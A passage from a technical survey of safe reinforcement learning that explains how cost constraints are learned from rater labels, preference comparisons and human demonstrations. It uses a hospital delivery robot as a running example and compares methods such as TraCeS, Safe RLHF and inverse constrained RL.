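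After each step of a run, the model estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1, and the step's cost is −ln(factor). An invented delivery run serves as an example.

| Step | Factor | Probability still acceptable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lift | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Enters the bay | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
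| Bumps the walking frame | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.61 |
| Hands over the medicine | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Training compares only the predicted probability with the rater's answer. The model learns to give the bump a low factor because the other steps also occur in many runs that the rater accepted. If it gave those steps low factors too, it would wrongly predict rejection for the accepted runs.

The designer then chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, say 90 per cent, which gives a budget of −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If the average total cost stays within this budget, the average predicted probability is at least 0.9. The converse does not hold. If 95 runs in 100 are certainly acceptable and the other five each have a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, but the average cost is 0.23, which is over the budget, so the agent has to be more careful.

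These costs explain the rater's verdict and do not measure the amount of harm. Once a run is unacceptable, further steps have little effect on the prediction, so a robot that has bumped one frame may receive almost no extra cost for bumping a second. Because the cost of a step also depends on what happened earlier, the policy needs the model's running summary of the run as part of its state.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. The average true cost stayed within the limit on all 12, with 2,627 to 8,832 labelled runs per task in addition to the initial training data. A simpler model that estimated the cost and the limit separately exceeded the limit on seven tasks. One difficulty for that model is that adding the same amount to a run's cost and to the limit leaves every label unchanged.

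TraCeS also compared reasonably well with the method of Chirra and colleagues, which was given the limit. On one task, a four-legged robot earned a reward of 2,885 with TraCeS and 2,221 with the older method, which used almost twice as many labelled runs. On the walking-robot task, the older method earned more, 2,798 against 2,211, but used 15,227 labelled runs to TraCeS's 5,735. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, usually with less reward.

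Each "labelled run" in these tests had more than one label. The rater, again a script, labelled the run every 20 steps on most tasks and every 5 on the rest. If a run was acceptable at step 20 but unacceptable at step 40, it crossed the limit between those steps. A person would only need to mark the first unacceptable checkpoint, because a run can't become acceptable again. With 5,000 runs and a single label at the end of each, the agent exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested, with an average cost of 50.8 on one of them.

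Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate label errors, which is fair for some tasks. But in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, flipping 5 per cent of the labels raised the average cost from 18.0 to 33.9.

A small test also used a human rater, who watched a simulated two-legged robot and said whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs in each of three repetitions, the robot stayed up in 67 per cent of test runs (20 of 30) with TraCeS and 50 per cent (15 of 30) with the older method. With only ten test runs per repetition, this difference is too small to show that either method is better with real people.

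### Comparisons and the zero point

To learn from comparisons, designers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the rater's choice to the difference between two scores. If Ĉ(A) and Ĉ(B) are the learned total costs of runs A and B, the probability that the rater picks A as the safer run is

P(A safer than B) = σ(Ĉ(B) − Ĉ(A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal costs give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73 per cent and 1.31 if it was 27 per cent. Training adjusts the cost model to reduce the average loss.

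Only the gap between the two costs appears in the formula. Adding 5 to the cost of every run changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can't tell the designer whether any run is within budget. The usual remedy is to ask the rater for a safe-or-unsafe label on each run as well. The model treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose cost is set to 0. The probability of the answer "safe" is then σ(−Ĉ), and the extra loss is

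- −log σ(−Ĉ) for a run that the rater calls safe
- −log σ(Ĉ) for a run that the rater calls unsafe.

Acceptable runs now tend to have negative costs and unacceptable ones positive costs, and the constraint becomes E[Ĉ] ≤ 0. As with any soft limit, runs below the limit can offset runs above it, but the number of acceptable runs needed to offset an unacceptable one now depends on the model's learned scores.

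This combination became well known through Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai and colleagues' 2024 method for training language models. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Raters compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons, together with the safety labels, train a cost model. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected cost below a threshold. Raters judge complete responses, so they don't need to find the harmful moment in a long sequence of actions. Safe RLHF uses a single cost for harmfulness in general, with no separate budget for each person.

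### Rare and severe harms

A cost model can rank every run correctly and still be badly wrong about the average cost. Suppose that out of 100 deliveries, 90 have a cost of 0 to the patient, nine have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 41. The mean is 0.5, exactly the patient's budget. If the model scores the worst delivery as 2 instead of 41, the ranking stays the same, but the estimated mean falls to 0.11, less than a quarter of the budget. The solver could then let the robot take the same risks about four and a half times as often, which would raise the true mean cost to about 2.3.

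A rater who always picks the safer run gives no information about whether the worst delivery had a cost of 2 or 41. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes gives a little, because mistakes are more common when two runs have similar costs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of mistakes measures the gap in cost, but only when the gap is small. A rater would make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons if the runs were 10 units apart and practically never if they were 40 units apart, so no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two gaps.

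The estimate becomes imprecise well before that point. The estimated gap is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters' choices that favour the safer run, so a small error in p shifts the estimate by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. An error of 0.1 percentage points shifts the estimated gap by 0.004 when p is 50 per cent, but by about 0.1 when p is 99 per cent. A designer can measure a large gap by comparing runs at many intermediate levels of severity and adding up the small gaps, but there may be no such runs between an ordinary bump and a severe accident.

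Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that this weakness affects trained agents. In tasks of this kind, most runs have a low cost and a few have a very high one (a heavy-tailed distribution), partly because a robot that hits one obstacle is often about to hit another. The Bradley–Terry models in their tests produced a more symmetric distribution whose mean was too low, and agents trained on them exceeded the true limit.

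Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. For a run that the rater calls unsafe, they replace the loss −log σ(Ĉ) with

−log σ(Ĉ − δ),

where δ is a positive number, usually 1 at the start. A score just above zero is no longer enough, and the loss keeps pushing unsafe runs higher. At a score of 0.5, for example, the upward push is about 65 per cent stronger than before. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, this loss gives every unsafe run a higher score than the ordinary safety loss does, and so produces a heavier tail.

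The method also adds a term that rewards the model for spreading out its scores, which gives the agent a clearer signal. During the agent's training, the method adjusts δ so that the model classifies the same share of runs as unsafe as the rater considers unsafe.

The table shows the average true cost in three tasks in which a simulated robot must avoid obstacles, with the reward in brackets.

| Task and limit | Trained on the true cost | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | With the dead zone |
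|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

The ordinary model's mistake would be hard to notice without the true costs. It correctly classified 82 per cent of runs on Button as safe or unsafe, compared with 80 per cent for the dead-zone model. It also estimated the agent's average cost at −0.5, just within the limit of zero, when the true cost was about a quarter over. A designer who checked only the model's accuracy and the agent's recorded cost would have chosen the worse model.

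Li and colleagues also tested the method of Chirra and colleagues with feedback on long stretches instead of single steps. The method erred in the opposite direction. On Goal, it estimated the agent's cost at 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, and the agent earned a reward of only 5.8. Assigning cost to every step of an unsafe run and ignoring the severity of the worst runs are separate errors, and which one matters more depends on the method.

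These results required 20,000 simulated queries per task, 18,000 before the agent's training and 2,000 during it. Without the later queries, the average cost on Goal was 22.7, over the limit of 20, because the agent's behaviour had moved away from the runs the model was trained on. The simulated rater never made a mistake, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

The dead zone is best understood as a safety margin, since it adds no information about how severe an accident was. In the example of the 100 deliveries, ten are over the limit whether the worst one costs 2 or 41. The labels, the comparisons and the share of unsafe runs used to adjust δ are the same in both cases, so the method would learn the same costs, which can't be right for both. A value of δ that suits a simulated obstacle course may be far too small for a ward where the worst accident is a broken hip. But a larger δ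 can make agents overcautious, as happened in these tests when δ was 2.

To learn about severity, the designer has to ask the rater either to place each harm in one of a few grades or to answer a separate question about serious injury, which would be used to train the patient's injury cost. In the example, that cost would record one serious injury in 100 deliveries, which is more than any sensible injury budget would allow.

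### Absolute labels instead of comparisons

Pandit and colleagues would drop comparisons from the cost model. They object that a comparison between two harmless responses still pushes one of them towards a higher cost. With k responses to the same prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so 20 responses give 190 comparisons and 20 labels. The comparisons can then outweigh the labels, and the model may score a harmless response as unsafe because the alternatives were even safer.

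This danger is real but less certain than Pandit and colleagues suggest. If the rater's answers are consistent, some set of scores satisfies all of them, with every safe response below zero and every unsafe one above. A flexible model can approach such scores with enough training. Comparisons are more likely to outweigh the labels when training stops early or the model is too simple to fit everything. Designers can also average the two losses separately, as Li and colleagues do, so that adding comparisons does not give the comparison loss more weight.

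The replacement is a language model with a classifier on top that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is trained only on responses people have labelled harmful or harmless. Pandit and colleagues report that it agreed with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. That model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock, while the new model gave the same reply 0.05. The training data changed too, so it may explain as much of the improvement as dropping comparisons does.

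They also replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed weight λ on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the excess at the best policy is at most R_max/λ. For example, with a maximum reward of 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess within 0.1. The word "certifiable" in the title refers to this guarantee, which concerns the learned cost and so does not cover types of harm that the classifier misses. Human evaluators preferred the resulting system's responses about 60 per cent of the time, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

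Absolute labels suit a per-person budget in one respect, because their zero point doesn't depend on which other runs the rater saw. But they don't solve the problem of severity. If a rater labels each of the 100 deliveries harmful or harmless, ten get the harmful label and the average label is 0.1, whether the worst delivery has a cost of 2 or 41.

### Staying within the limit while learning

In the experiments so far, agents learned partly by causing harm, because the robot has to bump into something before a rater can object. This does not matter in a simulator but does in a hospital, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that early exploration can be unsafe.

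Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this problem. Their method keeps every policy that the agent tries within its limits, with high probability, although it learns about rewards and costs only through human judgements. It has to start from a policy already known to be safe with some margin to spare. It then repeats the following steps:

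1. The agent runs its current policy, and several raters say whether each run is within the limit. The method converts the share who say yes into an estimated margin and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The agent makes small random changes to the policy. Raters compare the new runs with the old ones for reward and for safety, which shows which changes help.
3. The agent moves in a direction that increases the reward plus η log(margin), where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so it pushes the policy away from the limit. The step is also short enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

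The first step relies on raters disagreeing in a predictable way. If 73 per cent of them accept a run, the Bradley–Terry curve puts it about 1 unit inside the limit. If they all accept it, the curve shows only that the run is well inside.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three safety constraints. None of the policies it tried broke a limit. About two-thirds of the policies tried by an existing method, which adjusts Lagrange multipliers, broke one, though that method came closer to the best possible reward. Chen and colleagues also used their method to adjust eight parameters of a language model. It raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without breaking the limit. The existing method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of the policies it tried were over the limit.

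The method needs too many judgements to be practical with human raters for now. Even the less demanding version of the artificial problem used about 41 million in each run of 2,000 updates, all simulated with the same Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes. In theory, the leading term in the number of judgements grows 256-fold each time the designer halves the permitted error in the reward. The proof's guarantee also becomes much weaker as constraints are added, which is a problem for a robot with a separate budget for each person. Even under the most favourable constants, the guaranteed margin is nearly 9,000 times smaller with three constraints than with one, although the margins in the experiment were far larger than this minimum.

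Safety here also means that each policy stays within the limit on average, so a single run can still exceed it. To compare an old policy with a changed one, the method runs both with the same random numbers. This is possible in a simulator or with a language model, but a hospital can't repeat the robot's trip down a corridor with the same patient stepping out at the same moment.

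## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Recordings of nurses walking through a ward without colliding with anyone contain information about harm that raters don't have to supply. Because the recordings contain no examples of harm, a learner has to infer what the nurses were avoiding. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) does this by looking for behavior that would have earned more reward but that the nurses never chose. If a nurse could have reached the medicine cupboard sooner by another route and never took it, a constraint probably rules that route out.

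Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used an early form of this idea. They generated trajectories that completed the demonstrator's task at lower cost and treated each one as unsafe. An unsafe trajectory must contain at least one unsafe state, so these trajectories and the safe demonstrations together narrow down where the unsafe region can be.

### A grid with one forbidden cell

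In a simple example, a hospital ward is a 3-by-3 grid of cells. A nurse starts in the middle cell of the left column and has to reach the middle cell of the right column. Each step goes up, down or right and reduces the reward by 1, and no path visits a cell twice. A patient is resting in the centre cell, but the robot's simulator doesn't include the patient. The straight path through the centre takes two steps, while a detour along the top or bottom row takes four. In ten recorded trips, the nurse takes the top row six times and the bottom row four times.

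ICRL then works as follows:

1. The learner solves the task with the current constraint. There is none yet, so it goes straight through the centre.
2. The method compares the learner's behaviour with the nurse's. The learner always visits the centre, and the nurse never does.
3. The method raises the cost of whatever only the learner does, so the centre gets a cost of 1.
4. The learner solves the task again with a budget of zero. It now takes the detours, as the nurse does, and the loop stops.

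In a larger problem the loop runs for many rounds, because closing one shortcut leads the learner to the next.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

Several constraints can usually explain the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each one makes the recorded behaviour. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which demonstrators favour paths with a high reward but sometimes take worse ones:

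P(path) = e^(βR(path)) / Z.

R is the path's total reward, and β measures how strongly the demonstrator favors paths with higher reward. Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a cell removes the paths through it from this sum, so the remaining paths become more probable. On the ward grid, with β = 1, the nine possible paths have these probabilities.

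| Paths | Steps | No constraint | Centre forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the centre | 2 | 54% | 0 |
| Four others through the centre | 4 | 29% | 0 |
| Two others through the centre | 6 | 2% | 0 |
| Top row | 4 | 7% | 50% |
| Bottom row | 4 | 7% | 50% |

Forbidding the centre makes each of the nurse's trips about seven times as probable, and all ten together about 220 million times as probable.

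The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any path that a demonstrator took. Checking every combination of forbidden states, actions and features would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair, and that longer lists remove at least 63 per cent as much as the best list of the same length.

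The method stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted and recorded paths have the same distribution. Forbidding the centre of the ward grid reduces the divergence by 1.92, far above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the bottom-right corner had almost no reason to move that way. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the data well but many of the inferred constraints were false.

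Every demonstration must also obey the constraint. If the nurse cut through the centre cell once in an emergency, the method could no longer forbid it.

### Neural networks and soft limits

A list of cells does not suit a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that gives each state and action a score ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The cost is 1 − ζ. At each update, the network's parameters move in the direction

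average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ over the learner's runs,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to those parameters. This raises the score of what demonstrators do and lowers the score of what the learner does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel.

Between rounds of updates to the network, a constrained solver with a Lagrange multiplier retrains the learner. Retraining is slow, so the method updates the network several times on the same runs, reweighting the runs to account for changes in the network. It stops and collects new runs if the old ones become too unrepresentative. An extra term in the objective favours scores close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The method needs a simulator but not the equations that govern it.

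Both methods infer hard constraints. If nurses in a hurry squeeze past the patient on one trip in ten, a hard-constraint method has to treat squeezing past as allowed. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) instead infers a cumulative cost whose average per run the demonstrator keeps within a limit. It could give squeezing past a cost of 1 and allow an average of 0.1 per trip.

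The demonstrators' average cost can then serve as the budget, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. But this makes current practice the standard, so a robot that learned from careless ward staff would get a budget that is too high.

### Places that demonstrators never visit

Suppose the nurse had taken the top row on all ten trips out of habit. The greedy method would still forbid the centre first. The bottom row would then have half of the remaining probability, and forbidding a cell there would reduce the divergence by another 0.69, again well above the threshold. The method would therefore mark the bottom row as off limits, although nothing is there.

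Scobee and Sastry note that if any combination of states and actions can be a constraint, the most likely set of constraints always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Limiting the number of constraints prevents this, but makes the method more likely to miss real ones. For example, if a second patient is resting in a corner that no efficient route crosses, forbidding that corner barely improves the fit, so the method leaves that constraint out. The omission matters only if someone later gives the robot a task in that corner.

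Demonstrations of several tasks can reduce both errors. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each task has its own known reward but that all tasks share the same constraint. It treats learning as a game between two players. The first chooses a policy for each task to maximise that task's reward within the current constraint. The second chooses the constraint that most penalises those policies relative to the demonstrators, over all tasks combined. If a nurse who fetches linen uses the bottom row, the second player gains nothing by forbidding that row to the robot that delivers medicine.

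Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, as did taking their maximum. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

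Identifying a constraint exactly would take far more data. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which is up to 27 on the ward grid. Each policy must be optimal for its task, and none can be a mixture of the others.

They argue that a designer rarely needs this much, because the robot only has to be safe in the situations its tasks lead to. If future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, the number of demonstrated tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The learned policies then do almost as well as the demonstrators on both reward and cost. However, this guarantee covers the average over tasks, so a rare task can still be dangerous. It also assumes that all the demonstrators obey the same constraint, but nurses and porters may obey different ones.

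### A safe set without known rewards

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, summarise each demonstrator's behaviour by its average totals on a list of features. The agent may then use any policy whose totals lie in the convex set of weighted averages of the demonstrators' totals. This avoids having to ask why demonstrators passed up a route.

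Suppose that on an average trip, one nurse drives a trolley for 5 metres near the patient and 1 metre near the visitor, while another drives it for 1 metre near the patient and 5 metres near the visitor. A robot that averages 3 metres near each person is inside the safe set.

The method is safe because of a short piece of algebra. Suppose person i's expected cost is w_i · f, a weighted sum of the feature totals f. If every demonstrator k stays within that person's budget, then w_i · f_k ≤ d_i for all k. For any weights α_k that are not negative and add up to 1,

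w_i · (Σ_k α_k f_k) = Σ_k α_k (w_i · f_k) ≤ d_i.

The designer does not need to know w_i or d_i. The result holds for everyone, including people missing from the designer's list, which makes it especially useful for per-person budgets. But the features must capture each person's harm. If they record distance but not noise, the set does not protect a patient whom the robot keeps awake.

The drawback is that the set can be too restrictive, since it excludes driving 5 metres close to both people even if both would tolerate it. Kim and colleagues object that the agent can only replay what demonstrators did and may do very badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every state and action separately. With a few coarse features, a new route can have the same totals as an old one, so the agent has more freedom.

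*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes how to build a safe set from a decision tree, also without a known reward or simulator. The tree uses only the most informative features, which the paper hypothesizes should make it less likely than a convex set to overfit the demonstrations. A safety engineer can also read the tree's rules.

### States from which harm is inevitable

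On a grid, the nurse can stop or turn at every cell. A real nurse or robot has momentum, so a collision may become unavoidable well before it touches anyone. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that ICRL in this case learns the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the demonstrator can no longer prevent harm. This set is larger than the failure set, which contains only the states where harm has already happened.

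A demonstrator who never causes harm never enters a state from which harm is inevitable. The rules "avoid contact" and "avoid any state from which contact is inevitable" therefore produce the same behaviour, and no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish them.

Second, suppose the learner starts with no constraint and explores enough to visit every state sometimes. The best classifier for telling the learner's states from the demonstrator's gives each state the score

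log(learner's frequency / demonstrator's frequency).

The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits each state outside the larger set at least some of the time, the states with infinite scores are exactly that set. One task rarely covers all those states, but many tasks together may come close.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. One version of the car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the other by only 0.7. Each constraint, learned from about 200 demonstrations, resembled the set of states from which that car could not avoid a collision, as calculated by a separate program. This set was larger for the less agile car. Earlier experiments often used agile simulated robots, for which the states that make a collision inevitable are nearly the same as the collision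 states themselves, so the difference was easy to miss.

Learning the larger set has an advantage over using a contact indicator, because the cost rises as soon as a collision becomes unavoidable rather than only on contact. But the learned set depends on how quickly the demonstrator can stop and turn.

Suppose a nurse hurrying at 2 m/s can stop within 0.4 metres, while the robot needs 1 metre at the same speed. The nurse's demonstrations can rule out being within 0.4 metres of a patient at that speed, but they cannot show that 0.7 metres is too close for the robot. If the robot plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will start braking 1 metre from the patient, because braking later would take it into the forbidden region. If an engineer instead sets the robot to start braking at 0.4 metres, it will hit the patient at about 1.5 m/s.

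A robot that learns from a demonstrator less agile than itself will be too cautious. If a porter pushing a bed needs 2 metres to stop, a robot that learns from the porter has to start slowing down 2 metres from the patient, even though it can stop in 1 metre.

Qadri and colleagues also predict that a clumsy robot will be too cautious when it learns from a moderately agile demonstrator. This seems wrong if the demonstrator can make every move the robot can. Any course that keeps the robot safe would then keep the demonstrator safe too, so it would never pass through a state the demonstrator had to avoid.

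They suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every system avoided. In the ward, this would remove states that the porter avoids but the nurse does not, leaving a closer approximation to the failure set.

Even the failure set may not suit the robot, because a heavy robot can do more harm than a person through the same contact. Nurses touch patients as part of their work, so their demonstrations would suggest that contact is acceptable. To protect patients from the robot, a designer needs demonstrations from people moving something similar, such as a loaded trolley.

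### When the assumed reward is wrong

ICRL usually treats the demonstrator's reward as known. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how the inferred cost depends on that reward. If an action the demonstrator never takes would have earned more than the demonstrator's own behaviour, the action must have an extra cost. If it would have earned no more, the reward already explains why the demonstrator avoided it, so no added cost is needed.

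On the ward grid, a mistake about the reward can lead the method to infer a constraint that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose the centre cell is empty and the nurse takes the detours to check cupboards along the walls. If the designer's reward counts only steps, the calculation is the same as before and the method forbids the centre. The robot then takes four steps when two would be enough.

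Now suppose the patient is in the centre, but the designer wrongly believes that nurses avoid the centre because of a rough floor and includes a 5-point penalty for crossing it. Under the model, only 3.8 per cent of trips would then go through the centre. Forbidding the cell would reduce the divergence by just 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1, so the method adds no constraint. If the designer removes the penalty after someone repairs the floor, the robot will drive through the centre, straight towards the patient.

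Scobee and Sastry offer a partial remedy. They first infer a reward from demonstrations recorded without the obstacle, then use it to explain what people do when the obstacle is present. A hospital could similarly record nurses when a bay is empty and again when a patient is in it. This works only if nothing else about the nurses' work changes.

### Whether inverse reinforcement learning is enough

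Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning explains behaviour with a reward function alone. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can do what ICRL does with less difficulty. An ICRL method has to adjust the cost c, the multiplier λ and the policy, each of which depends on the others. But the learner receives only the combined reward r − λc. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate, the method can learn λc directly as a single penalty, without a separate multiplier.

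Hugessen and colleagues compared inverse reinforcement learning with ICRL on five tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In most of the tasks, a simulated robot has to stay out of part of a track. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of runs with a violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics. Their best version of inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than the standard ICRL method on all four statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations.

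The result shows that the simpler method can compete, but not that it is generally better, because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and results varied widely between repetitions. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

Yue and colleagues replied that the simpler method learns faster but generalises less well. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for ICRL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring constants. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, this factor is 10,000, although the actual difference in samples needed may be much smaller.

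Their argument about generalisation uses two paths, one of which passes through an unsafe state. The table gives their example with numbers filled in.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Original reward with a penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward in a new setting | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New reward with the same penalty | 1 | 0.5 |

The penalty is large enough to explain the demonstrator's choice in the original setting, but the agent takes the unsafe path in the new one. A hard constraint would rule out that path in both settings.

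Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four small gridworlds. To create new versions of the grids, they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. Inverse reinforcement learning reached a good policy sooner in the original grids, but the penalties it learned there led to constraint violations in the new ones. The costs ICRL learned kept the agent safe in both.

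This is strong evidence against reusing a fixed penalty, but weaker evidence against using inverse reinforcement learning to learn a cost. Hugessen and colleagues had proposed using the learned function as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. In the example, a budget of zero on the learned cost of 1.5 would have ruled out the unsafe path in both settings. However, a neural network may give small positive costs to harmless states, and a zero budget would then forbid them too.

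ICRL also loses its guarantee when the budget is positive. Yue and colleagues explain that changes in the environment's dynamics can then offset the learned cost, although changes in the reward alone cannot.

The difference between a penalty and a constraint also matters when demonstrations come from several tasks. On the ward grid, the detour takes two extra steps, so a penalty of 2.5 keeps the robot out of the centre. If an urgent delivery doubles the cost of each step, the detour adds 4 to the total cost, and a penalty of 2.5 is too small to keep the robot out. Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning can fail to produce safe policies, but Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their own method, which rescales the learned cost for each task. A designer with per-person budgets should likewise keep each person's cost separate from its multiplier,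 so that the solver can adjust λ_i for each new task.

### Learning without unsafe data

In the basic ICRL loop, the learner has to try forbidden shortcuts before the method can penalise them. Offline methods avoid this by learning only from recordings, but the main earlier method of this kind, ICSDICE, also needs recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a method from October 2026 that uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward. It has three parts:

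1. A neural network learns from the demonstrations how the state changes after each action.
2. The method looks for moments when a small change of action would have increased the reward. If the demonstrator was doing as well as possible, a constraint must have prevented the change, so the learned cost should be at its limit there.
3. The method makes random changes to short stretches of the demonstrations and uses the network from the first part to predict the results. If a changed stretch promises more reward than the original, including the reward expected afterwards, the method treats it as unsafe and raises its cost.

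The third part automates the reasoning about the nurse's shortcut, but only simulates the shortcut in a model. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, a changed stretch with a higher total reward must break the constraint at some step. The proof does not identify the step, so the method raises the average cost of the whole stretch, which also raises the cost of some harmless steps.

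In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE, which also used the possibly unsafe recordings. In a zigzag maze, a robot that planned its route with the inferred map spent 9.3 per cent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 20.9 per cent for ICSDICE. Even a robot with the true map spent 6 per cent of its time there, because it cut across corners.

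The method also reduced violations on five simulated walking and running tasks, by between 35 and 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to stay out of a blocked area, the number of steps in violation fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000, and the average reward rose from 2,265 to 2,449. Fifteen violations per 1,000 steps would still be far too many if each one were a collision with a patient. On the other tasks, the reduction in violations sometimes came with a lower reward.

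If the designer already knows the form of the constraint, one demonstration can be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested a related method on a simulated running robot that had to stay ahead of a point on a track. They gave the method the form of this constraint but not the point's position, which it estimated as −2.98 when the true value was −3. For the four-legged robot it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, which would keep the robot out of some safe areas. They attribute the larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

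Human demonstrators will often be far from optimal. If a nurse has never noticed a faster route, the method will treat it as forbidden. Its predictions are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where it searches for shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues note that uncertainty-aware versions of ICRL are meant to reduce the risk of violations, but these versions still have to learn by interacting with the environment.

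A designer can also skip the cost function. Papadopoulos and Vouros, in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, learn a policy from safe demonstrations and known rewards. Their method balances caution against a greater chance of high-reward runs that may contain unsafe steps. Such a policy may be enough for one task, but it doesn't provide a cost for each person to compare with that person's budget.

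### Tests with real people

Almost all of these results come from simulators. Gaurav and colleagues also used real-world highway driving scenarios, and Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the walkers' reward from recordings made without the obstacle. Their method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as blocked, but these were enough to make paths through the others unlikely. It also marked three clear squares as blocked.

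This is encouraging evidence for fixed obstacles, which affect every walker in much the same way. But patients move, and nurses treat them differently depending on how frail they are. A nurse may also keep away from a patient to avoid waking them, to protect their privacy or to prevent an infection from spreading, and the recorded path could be the same in each case.

Simulated demonstrations also avoid the hardest problems. In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, for example, an algorithm produced the demonstrations by maximising the known reward within the true constraint. The assumed reward was therefore correct, and the demonstrator had no habits or errands that the learner could mistake for a constraint.

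## Separating one person's harm from another's in shared data

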